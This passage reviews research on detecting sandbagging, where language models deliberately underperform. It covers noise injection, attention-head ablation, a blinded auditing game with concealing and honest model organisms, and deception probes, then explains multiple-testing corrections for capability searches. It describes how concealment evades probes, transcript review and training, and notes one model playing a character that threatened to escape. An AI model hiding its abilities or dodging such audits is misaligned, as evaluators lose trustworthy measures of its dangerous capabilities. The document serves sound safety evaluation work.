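The results of Tice and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that the rises are distinctive enough to need no comparison with an honest model. The highest average ratio for an honest model was 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging one was 1.18, which leaves little room for a threshold that works everywhere. Honest models also get ratios above 1 by luck, because $m$ is the best of many scores. Suppose an honest model scores 50% on 100 questions, 50 of the altered versions have too little noise to lower that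 score, and their scores vary by 3 points, as in the earlier example of prompts sharing the same questions. The best of the 50 will score about 57% on average, which gives a ratio of about 1.13. The evaluator should rerun the best version on new questions and put an honest reference model through the same sweep.

A large ratio can also overstate how much ability has returned. A score can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3-medium scored below 10% before the noise. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. If a model deliberately avoids the right answers and scores 5%, noise that reduces it to guessing will give a ratio of 5 without recovering any knowledge. The rise shows a capability only if the score goes well above 25%.

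Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell sandbagging models from honest ones by the ratio alone. It was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not been trained on. If it erred equally often on both kinds of model, then in a search where one model in a hundred sandbags, only about 20% of the models it flagged would be sandbagging. More false alarms could come from models that openly refuse hazardous questions or answer in the wrong format, since noise might disrupt these habits and improve their scores even though they had concealed nothing.

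### Switching off attention heads

Noise disturbs the whole network, including the parts that do useful work. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) try to disturb only the parts involved in concealment. They target attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from one token to another. A large model has thousands of them.

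They gave four models the same 400 multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one to answer correctly and one that encouraged wrong answers. For each pair of heads, they measured how closely the two heads' outputs varied together from question to question, and treated the strongest quarter of these relationships as connections. An algorithm then sorted the heads into communities with many connections among their members. Under the instruction that encouraged wrong answers, heads had fewer connections within their own communities. This held for all four models and all four sorting algorithms they tried. The drops were small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the instruction to answer correctly changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

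They then selected the heads that had lost the most connections and set their output to zero at the last token before the answer. In all 16 combinations of model and algorithm, this raised the sandbagging model's score by more than zeroing the same number of random heads did on average. The 16 results are not independent, since the four algorithms worked on the same data. Some of the random sets matched the selected heads by layer and some by number of connections, so neither layer nor number of connections explains the effect.

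With the honest instruction, switching off the selected heads reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Switching off heads, like adding noise, gives the model no right answers to learn from, so a gain is hard to attribute to teaching. A stronger version of the method replaces each selected head's output with a small adjustment learned from correct demonstrations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Because this version involves training, a gain could mean, as with any fine-tuning, that the training revealed the ability or that it taught it.

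Niyigaba and colleagues also ran noise injection on the same models. They chose the settings on separate questions, which removes the luck of picking the best run, and averaged five trials. These are the scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, for models with an instruction to underperform:

| Model | Without intervention | Noise injection | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 71% |
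| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 77% |

Adding noise restored much of Qwen's performance but none of GPT-OSS's. On Llama, the results of the five trials had a standard deviation of 19 points, so a single trial could easily have missed the hidden ability.

Noise did even worse on models with the concealment trained into their weights. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise and about 52% with the trained heads. Two others were locked by circuit-breaking, training that scrambles the internal activity behind the answers, and both scored practically zero with noise. The small number of demonstrations probably also limited ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the password-locked models only to 28% and 18%. Five worked examples in the prompt did as well as the trained heads on one of these models and better on the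 other (51% and 58%), without access to the weights.

The attention-head method needs recordings of a model concealing more in one condition than in another. Researchers can easily create these conditions in a laboratory by changing the model's instructions, but an evaluator with a suspect model may not know of any condition in which it is honest. The tests of honest behavior also used the same four models, with a different instruction. They show that the intervention does little damage when a model is trying its best, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate for models that had nothing to hide.

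## A blinded test of the methods on models with known answers

Researchers testing a detection method usually know which of their models have a hidden property, so they can keep adjusting the method until it gives the right answer. In an auditing game, one team builds a set of models, some with a hidden property, and a second team has to work out which ones those are without being told. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the results of such a game in December 2025. Baobab, Cedar and Oak, described in earlier sections, come from it. Three of the five models in the final game had no hidden property, so the second team could raise false alarms as well as miss hidden properties.

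### The rules of the game

A red team of three or four people prepared the models and chose the tests. Cedar and Oak concealed ability by imitating a weaker model, Cedar on several kinds of task and Oak only on "capture the flag" hacking exercises. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not conceal any ability. Baobab and Oak both used double negatives and repeated answer options. Maple occasionally switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct padded with 300 extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, so it had 73 billion parameters but the ability of a model with eight billion.

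The tests covered reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The red team kept 21 combinations of model and test. It dropped four others, mostly because its own training had lowered an honest model's score or because the model ran too slowly.

The blue team, also three or four people, received the models' weights and test results. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. In the second it had 80 more and could also train the models. It received no feedback between the phases. It could compare each test model with one model it knew to be honest, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rules barred it from comparing the test models with one another or trying to work out which public models they came from, because the game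 was meant to resemble an audit of a single unfamiliar model.

The team estimated the probability that each model was concealing ability. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to both concealing models and at most 50% to every honest one. A referee also had to rate the legibility of the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7.

### The verdicts

| Model | Truth | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two | Outcome |
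|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% | False alarm in both phases |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% | False alarm, then cleared |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% | False alarm in both phases |
| Cedar | Concealing | 25% | 96% | Missed, then caught |
| Oak | Concealing | 93% | 49% | Caught, then missed |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. In its phase-one report, the team described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". Labeling all five models honest without examining them would have been correct for three.

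In phase one the team flagged four models, but only one was concealing anything. That is a precision of 25%, when a model picked at random had a 40% chance of being a concealer. This doesn't show that the methods are worse than guessing, because tossing a coin for each of the five models would get one or fewer right 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The team's credences also can't quite be taken as its real probability estimates, because Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated them to meet the winning conditions. That would explain why two of the phase-two credences are 49%.

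Even the one success in phase one was partly luck. The team suspected Oak most strongly, at 92%, on BIG-Bench Hard. Oak did score below the model it was made from on that benchmark, but the red team had not trained it to conceal anything there. The team's suspicion was 75% on the hacking exercises, where Oak was concealing ability.

### Reading transcripts

The blue team searched transcripts by hand and with automated tools for mistakes that seemed deliberate or inconsistent. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which were the kind a weaker model makes.

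The search found much that looked suspicious in the honest models. An automated agent that read Baobab's answers to GPQA Diamond pointed to impossible arithmetic and garbled words, which honest models also produce. It also noted that Baobab's accuracy was 49.9% and suggested that the model might be aiming for half marks to look neither weak nor strong, but similar reasoning could make almost any score look suspicious.

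Yew is the more worrying case because it had no odd habits. It computes exactly the same function as the reference model, which the team knew to be honest. The team suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. They had expected the suspects to be more capable than the reference, so they mistook ordinary weakness for pretence. Reading more of Yew's output would probably not have helped, since a strong model that imitates a weak one closely enough writes much the same text as it does.

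The automated search also found behavior the red team hadn't known about. In one of 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, Maple took on the character of "Stein", who threatened to break out of a virtual dungeon and hunt down his captor. Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple may not deserve to be called benign. The transcript is odd, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Maple was hiding any ability.

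### Trying prompts

Most of the phase-one verdicts rested on prompting. The team tried 16 system prompts, including a psalm, a long prayer and several instructions to do badly. The team reasoned that a psalm should not improve an honest model's performance, so any improvement would be a sign of concealment.

Honest models improved after reading irrelevant text. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking exercises was the method's only true positive.

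The team ran 16 prompts on 21 combinations of model and test, for 336 comparisons, and struggled to repeat them often enough to rule out chance. Under the assumptions used earlier for 100 shared questions, the best of 16 useless prompts would look about 5 points better if each ran once, and about 3 points better if each ran three times. A few gains of 8 points by chance would not be very surprising in a search this wide. Taylor and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found no significant difference in average gains between cases with and without concealment.

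The team made a different mistake with tic-tac-toe. Maple won or drew 5% of its games, while the much smaller reference model did so in 97%. When the team put a transcript of a successful game in Maple's prompt, its success rate rose to 48%, which the team took as strong evidence of concealment. But the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the game in the prompt.

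### Deception probes

The team's probes followed the role-play recipe described in the previous section. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. This was the best evidence anyone had in phase one, but the team gave Cedar a credence of only 25% because it didn't trust the probes.

The red team had guessed that double negatives and repeated options would trigger the probes, and they did on both Baobab and Oak. The blue team could see which words triggered them but had no clean way to subtract the words' effect.

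Maple's scores looked high because the team had used a small set of very simple, harmless conversations as its baseline, such as one asking for the capital of France. The excess disappeared when the experimenters later switched to a larger and more varied set.

Oak's probe failed completely. To check each probe, the team instructed the model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's score rose. Oak's didn't, so the team ignored that probe. In an informal commentary, Taylor, a member of the red team, and Bloom, the referee, say they still don't know why it failed when the probe for Baobab, which had the same habits, only became noisy.

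The recipe itself may be weaker than it first appeared. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the study in *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

### Training on a single demonstration

In phase two, the blue team chose a question that a suspect kept getting wrong and Claude Opus 4 kept getting right. It trained the suspect repeatedly on Claude's answer to that one question and then retested it. For lack of time, the team did not train Yew at all and did not train any model on the hacking exercises or tic-tac-toe. The experimenters filled in those results after the game. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

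| Model | Reasoning | Programming | Science | Hacking | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (concealing) | 17 | 9 | 17 | 28 | 41 |
| Oak (concealing on hacking only) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 36 | – |
| Baobab (honest) | 0 | 2 | 10 | – | 70 |
| Maple (honest) | 0 | 0 | 5 | – | 54 |
| Yew (honest) | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Reference (honest) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With tic-tac-toe excluded, a rule that flagged any gain above 12 points would have caught both concealing models and cleared all the honest ones. This is the most encouraging result in the game, but nobody could have known in advance to choose 12 points, and a threshold of 10 would have wrongly flagged Baobab and the reference model. With tic-tac-toe included, no threshold separates the concealing models from the honest ones, because Baobab and Maple, both honest, gained more on it than either concealing model did on any task. They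 could win by replaying the demonstration, so training had taught them a sequence of moves rather than revealed a hidden ability.

Comparing Yew with the reference model gives a rough idea of how noisy these gains are. The two were identical in function before training, but one gained nothing on programming and the other gained 8 points. Some of that difference may come from the training settings, which also differed.

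The procedure also inflated every gain. The team tested each model at six stages, including before training, and kept the best score, so a gain could never be negative. If each score varied by 3 points by chance, a model that training hadn't changed would appear to gain about 4 points on average.

A large gain can also overstate how much ability a model was concealing. Oak rose from 28% to 64% on the hacking exercises, but its password raised it only to 41%, so about 13 points of the 36-point gain were concealed ability. The Llama model it was made from scored 56%, which means the red team's training had apparently lowered Oak's score by about 15 points even with the password. The rest of the gain looks like recovery from that loss plus the sort of improvement that honest models also showed.

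The blue team failed to detect Oak's concealment in phase two because it had no time to train Oak on the hacking exercises themselves. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming instead and saw no improvement on hacking, so its credence that Oak was concealing ability fell from 93% to 49%. In Cedar, which underperformed broadly, training in one area did carry over to others, and one science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points. Almost nothing carried over in Oak, because it concealed only one skill. The team took the lack of improvement as evidence of honesty, but this kind of training could not have exposed Oak.

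Improvement that carries over from one kind of task to another is not a sign of concealment either. A programming demonstration improved the reference model's reasoning by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests mostly lowered their scores, although it had restored hidden performance in some earlier studies.

### Methods tried after the answers were known

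The experimenters then tested more methods, this time knowing which models were concealing ability. Adding noise to the weights raised Cedar's and Oak's scores slightly more on tasks where they were concealing ability. The best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the original on those tasks, compared with 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. But the gains correlated (0.74) with how far a model had fallen below the one it was made from, whether or not its password was in place. Adding noise therefore seems to detect any underperformance, including accidental underperformance.

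Probes trained on instructed underperformance did about as well as the deception probes. They responded to Cedar on some tests but did not detect Oak. Asking each model to predict the user's next message did not separate the two groups either. The reason for trying this was that a concealing model might expect the user to be more suspicious.

Sparse autoencoders showed that features labelled as hedging or as explaining a programming error were unusually active in Cedar and Oak. Such features can look incriminating even in an honest model. In the honest Llama model that Cedar and Oak came from, the strongest feature during the tests concerned refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An investigator who had seen that feature in a suspect model might well have flagged it.

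### The easier trial game

Before the final game, the teams held a practice round in which the blue team had 40 person-hours to investigate five models. Two of them, Tarun and Beren, were concealing capabilities, and the other three were honest, ordinary public models with no added habits. The blue team raised no false alarms, giving the honest models a 15%, 15% and 30% chance of concealing capabilities. It caught Tarun, which it gave a 91% chance, but missed Beren, which it gave 49%.

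Tarun made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table. Beren imitated weaker models, and its mistakes were harder to tell from honest ones. Prompting seemed to improve Beren's scores by 5 to 10 points on two tests, but the gains did not consistently recur when the team reran the tests.

People still had to read what the software flagged. One tool searched for passages in which a model seemed to fail on purpose, and by far the most hits (73) came from Davor, an unmodified model that kept leaving out closing brackets. Ranking the models by number of hits would have wrongly made Davor look the most suspicious.

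Taylor and colleagues attribute the false alarms in the final game largely to the models' odd habits. That explanation fits Baobab and Maple better than Yew, which had no odd habits. The two games also differed in their models, tests and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one change. The rise from false alarms on none of three models to false alarms on all three has a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

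### What three false alarms out of three are worth

Suppose for a moment that the three honest models were a random sample of honest models. The lowest false-alarm rate compatible with three flags out of three, at the usual 95% level, is the value of $f$ for which

$$f^3 = 0.025, \qquad f \approx 0.29$$

The interval therefore runs from 29% to 100%. For phase two, with two flags out of three, it runs from 9% to 99%, and for the trial game, it runs from 0% to 71%. These intervals overlap too much to tell from the game whether access to training reduced false alarms.

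The models also weren't a random sample, because the red team designed them to mislead and picked tests on which honest models would look bad. One blue team judged all three. The interval is some evidence of how this blue team performs against this red team, but it can't serve as a false-alarm rate for audits in general. Taylor and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

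The exercise is hard to repeat because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, a team can't play the same game again once it knows the answers. They also cite an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. That higher rate isn't directly comparable with one in five, because the earlier game had no honest models and so didn't test how readily those teams would have accused one.

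The concealing models in this test may also differ from real ones. Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model, and a computer could check the answers to every test. Taylor and Bloom suspect that training a model to imitate a weaker one gives it something like a reflex, and that the model doesn't internally represent itself as underperforming. If so, a deception probe might have little to detect. They hope others will test another model, Willow, which was not ready in time and may represent its underperformance more explicitly.

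Cooney and colleagues pursue this objection. They count a model as lying only if it believes the opposite of what it says. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them met this condition. They then trained 13 models that stated the hidden fact in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One of these models underperformed at mathematics only when the question was in English.

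Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the underlying models lied on instruction. On the 13 trained models, this fell to between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lying. The three detectors did badly even on models that apparently had the beliefs, so a lack of genuine belief can't fully explain why the probes struggled in the auditing game.

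*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) also reports false alarms on harmless training. Its activation probes flagged 99% of the examples from models with benign fine-tuning.

### Removing concealment without detecting it

The blue team lost, but one of its methods, training on a single demonstration of the task, always brought both concealing models up to or above the scores they reached with their passwords. An evaluator who needs an accurate score, but doesn't need to know which models are hiding ability, could therefore train every suspected model this way.

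A false alarm has different consequences for such an evaluator. The rise in Baobab's science score from 55% to 65% led the blue team to keep accusing an honest model, but it would have given this evaluator a better estimate of the model's ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to investigate this kind of training for dangerous-capability tests, even when they can't detect concealment.

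As Oak shows, the model has to be trained on the dangerous task itself, which is often difficult. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no ideal answer to train on. Demonstrations from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model normally thinks. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often can't train the model at all. A model that hides its abilities for its own reasons might also perform well whenever it recognises that it is being trained, and keep hiding them elsewhere.

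In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) describe a way to restore hidden ability without a demonstration. In three models of seven or eight billion parameters, they traced the decision to underperform to one direction in the activations. Setting that direction to its honest value at a single layer restored the full ability. An auditor would first need to know the honest value, which is easier to find in a model with a known password than in a suspect model.

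A developer might successfully train a copy of a model to stop hiding an ability, test the copy, and then release the original. The test score would be accurate, but the released model would still hide the ability. Taylor and colleagues continue to recommend work on detection, partly because evaluators need a way to check whether their attempts to remove the concealment have worked.

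## Correcting for many tests when the list is fixed in advance

The blue team's prompt search in the auditing game involved 336 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team could expect about 17 false alarms even if no prompt made any difference. Statisticians have standard corrections for this problem, which work when the evaluator fixes the list of tests before seeing any results. (Searches that choose each test in the light of earlier results need other tools, such as e-values.)

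### How false alarms add up

Suppose an evaluator runs $m$ independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and there is nothing to find in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 independent tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Even a very strict test is likely to produce a false alarm if the search is wide enough. *Testing* gives the example of a DNA test that wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons. If the police compare an innocent person's DNA with 800,000 profiles, the chance of at least one false match is 55%.

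Evaluators can easily undercount the tests in a capability search because the choices multiply. Suppose an evaluator reads a model's activations on five tasks with 16 prompts each, at four checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and 30 layers, and tries three cut-offs for what counts as a success. That makes 5 × 16 × 4 × 30 × 3 = 28,800 tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 1,440 would come out positive in a model with no hidden capabilities.

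Evaluators have to count every test they ran, including those left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, ranks nine models by MMLU score. The correction covers all 36 pairs of models because a ranking compares every model with every other, even though a reader would mostly look at the eight gaps between neighbours. After the correction, three of those eight gaps are not significant.

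Some choices increase the overall false-alarm rate less than they appear to. If an evaluator raises an alarm when a probe's score passes any of three thresholds, the overall rate is the rate for the lowest threshold, because any score that passes a higher threshold also passes the lowest.

The evaluator also has to decide which tests belong on the same list, or "family" in statistical terms. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how models edit code, uses separate families of 10, 15 and 5 tests for three of its experiments. If each family has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, the chance across all three could be as high as 15%. Separate families are reasonable when the experiments answer separate questions. But if an alarm from any of the experiments would delay a model's release, all their tests belong in one family.

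### Two error rates to control

Let $R$ be the number of results that a search flags and $V$ the number of those that are false alarms. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \geq 1) \qquad\qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

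The $\max$ only prevents division by zero when the search flags nothing. If no effects are real, every flagged result is false and the two rates are equal. When some effects are real, the FDR is lower, so a search that only has to control the FDR can use a looser threshold and find more of the real effects.

An FDR of 5% is an average over many imagined repetitions of the search. *Testing* points out that the share of false alarms in any one search could be much higher or lower. An evaluator who flags four results under a 5% FDR can't conclude that all four are real.

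The Stanford lecture slides *Testing multiple hypotheses* suggest controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) when a test has to give a definitive answer, and the false discovery rate (FDR) when it picks out candidates for further study. By that rule, an evaluator would control the FDR when listing suspicious prompts to rerun, and the FWER before claiming publicly that a model is hiding its abilities.

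### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$ and flags a result only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the FWER is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold as it goes down the list. It flags the $k$-th p-value if

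$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{m - k + 1}$$

and stops at the first one that fails. To see why this is safe, suppose that $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. At most $m - m_0$ other results can come before the first of these in the sorted list, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses gives a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer results.

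The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the FDR at a chosen level $q$. It finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the $k$ smallest p-values. The table applies all three procedures to the same ten p-values, with $\alpha$ and $q$ both set to 0.05. Bold marks the thresholds for flagged results.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
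|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | **0.005** | **0.0050** | **0.005** |
| 2 | 0.002 | **0.005** | **0.0056** | **0.010** |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | **0.0063** | **0.015** |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | **0.020** |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | **0.025** |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
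| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Flagged** | 7 without correction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Benjamini–Hochberg can flag a p-value that is above its own threshold, because it flags the largest p-value that passes its threshold and every smaller one. If the seventh p-value had been 0.034 instead of 0.045, it would have passed its threshold of 0.035, and the procedure would have flagged all seven.

Benjamini–Hochberg relies on an estimate of the share of flagged results that are false alarms. An evaluator who runs $m$ tests and flags every p-value up to $t$ should expect at most $mt$ false alarms, and dividing $mt$ by the number of flagged results gives the estimate. With $t = 0.019$, the estimate is 0.19 / 5, or 3.8%. With $t = 0.034$, it is 0.34 / 6, or 5.7%, which is over the limit.

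By the same estimate, only about 7% of the seven uncorrected results would be false, because chance alone would rarely produce so many small p-values out of ten. The correction matters far more when almost none of the candidates are real, as in the earlier example, where 1% were real and about 85% of the hits were false.

These corrections also give different results in real studies. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) discusses a cancer drug trial that compared 18 outcomes and reported six p-values below 0.05 without correction. Bonferroni would have kept two of the six, and Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept four. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, one candidate rule failed under Bonferroni but passed under Holm, after six others had passed.

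In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), the correction seems to have removed a false alarm. The study tests for hidden reasoning in 16 combinations of software, model and dataset. Seven were significant without correction and six after the Holm correction. The combination that lost significance was a negative control, a case chosen because there should be nothing to find.

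The study also tried 63 subsets of its indicators in each combination. On one dataset, 84% to 91% of these results were significant without correction. Holm reduced this to 65% to 84%, while Benjamini–Hochberg left it unchanged. When nearly every result is significant, Benjamini–Hochberg compares the largest significant p-values with thresholds close to the uncorrected 0.05, so it removes very few results.

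Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the evaluator can compare directly with 0.05. Bonferroni's are the original p-values multiplied by $m$. Holm's are harder to interpret, because each one is raised, if necessary, to match the adjusted value of the next smaller p-value. In *evalci*, the three non-significant gaps have different original p-values but the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. An evaluator should use Holm's adjusted values only to decide whether a result passes.

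### Tests that rise and fall together

Bonferroni and Holm control the FWER however the tests depend on one another, but they can be stricter than necessary. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that Bonferroni adds up the chances of error as if no two false alarms ever happened together. Knowing that the tests are independent barely loosens the threshold, which for 100 tests rises from Bonferroni's 0.0005 to 0.000513. A much looser threshold is safe only if false alarms tend to happen together.

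Tests in a capability search often give correlated results, because prompts share the same questions, neighbouring layers carry much the same information, and checkpoints saved close together behave alike. Suppose 100 tests are really ten different tests, each repeated in ten wordings that always give the same result. A threshold of about 0.005 would then be enough, ten times looser than Bonferroni's.

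The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that its guarantee also holds under a broad kind of positive dependence, in which a high score on one test makes high scores on the others more likely. Their examples include comparing many treatments with a single control, which closely resembles comparing many prompts with one baseline.

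For any other dependence, they replace $q$ with a smaller value:

$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

The divisor is about 2.9 for ten tests and 5.2 for 100. On the ten p-values in the table, this version flags only two results, the same as Bonferroni. It covers cases such as separate tests of whether a model overuses option A, B, C or D, where more of one answer means fewer of the others. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the worst case as bizarre and rare in practice, so the ordinary procedure is usually a reasonable choice when the tests share questions.

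A permutation test takes account of the dependence in the data without a formula for it. Suppose an evaluator has one fixed probe for each of 30 layers, and runs them all on 200 texts, half honest and half deceptive. The evaluator shuffles the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the texts, recalculates how well each probe separates the two groups, and records the best result from any layer. After many shuffles, these records show how good the best of the 30 probes looks when the labels mean nothing. If $T_j$ is the real result for layer $j$, and $M_b$ the best result in shuffle $b$ out of $B$, the adjusted p-value is

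$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \geq T_j\}}{B + 1}$$

Shuffling keeps each text's scores from all 30 layers together, so layers that agree in the real data also agree in the shuffled data. If they agree closely, the best of 30 probes scores little better than a single probe, so the threshold is looser. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) warn in *Measurement Under Selection* that this method controls the FWER when no test has a real effect, but that if some effects are real, the guarantee for the remaining tests needs further conditions.

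The texts must also be independent. *Testing* shows why by entering a small set of plant weights twice, which lowers the p-value from 0.047 to 0.004 without adding any information. If an evaluator writes 20 versions of each of ten questions, the resulting 200 questions are not independent, and correcting for the number of tests won't fix the p-values.

### Finding something without knowing where

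Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether there is anything to find. *You've Changed* (2025) tests many features of a model's text to detect whether a provider has altered the model. If any feature passes the Bonferroni threshold, the evaluator can conclude that the model has changed in at least one respect.

The Bonferroni correction works well for one strong effect but can miss many weak ones. If 100 independent tests each measure a real effect of half a standard error, at least one will pass the Bonferroni threshold only about 23% of the time, but a single test of their average will detect the effect almost every time. A model that underperforms slightly on every task would therefore be easier to catch from its average score than from separate tests.

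Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use both approaches to check whether a model saw particular documents in training, which can reveal whether test questions leaked. They test whether any documents in a collection leaked by comparing all of the collection's scores with those of documents known to be absent from the training data. They identify which documents leaked by calculating a p-value for each one from the same comparison and applying Benjamini–Hochberg.

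Evaluators could compare a suspect model with honest reference models in the same way, but they would need many references. If the p-value comes from the suspect's rank among $n$ references, it can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With five references, the minimum is 1 in 6, however extreme the suspect's result. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 references, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests requires at least 1,999.

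### What a correction costs in misses

Every correction lowers the power of each test, which is its sensitivity to an effect of a given size. Suppose that a new prompt really does raise a model's score from 40% to 50%, and that the evaluator tests each prompt on its own sample of $n$ questions. For a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)/n}} - z_\alpha\right)$$

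where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires. With 200 questions for each prompt, the true gain is about 2.02 standard errors. A single test at 0.05 requires 1.645, so its power is $\Phi(0.375)$, or about 65%. Bonferroni for 100 tests requires 3.29, which reduces the power to about 10%.

| Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Power with 200 questions per arm | Questions per arm for 65% power |
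|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 65% | 200 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 29% | 430 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 10% | 660 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3% | 890 |

An evaluator who runs 100 tests with 200 questions per arm and applies a Bonferroni correction will miss a real ten-point gain nine times out of ten. Without the correction, each test would have a 65% chance of detecting the gain, and restoring that chance takes about 660 questions per arm. A search with 1,000 tests needs only about a third more questions per arm than one with 100.

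Giving both prompts the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If 20% of the questions go from wrong to right with the new prompt and 10% go from right to wrong, about 390 shared questions give the same statistical power as 660 separate questions for each prompt.

Benjamini–Hochberg helps most when the tests have enough data. If ten of 100 independent tests have a real ten-point gain, Benjamini–Hochberg detects about 85% of these gains with 660 questions per arm, compared with 65% for Bonferroni. With 200 questions per arm, it is hardly better than Bonferroni, because too few p-values are small enough to relax the threshold.

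### Corrections in studies of biological risk

Two published studies of whether language models help people with dangerous biology handled this problem differently. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on five tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and the researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

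Accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. The researchers ran one-sided tests for each measure, task and group, and none of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, with a significance threshold of 0.001 for each. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that, without a correction.

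Public criticism focused mainly on the correction (Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study had one obvious question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single question fixed in advance needs no correction, so in his view OpenAI had understated the risk.

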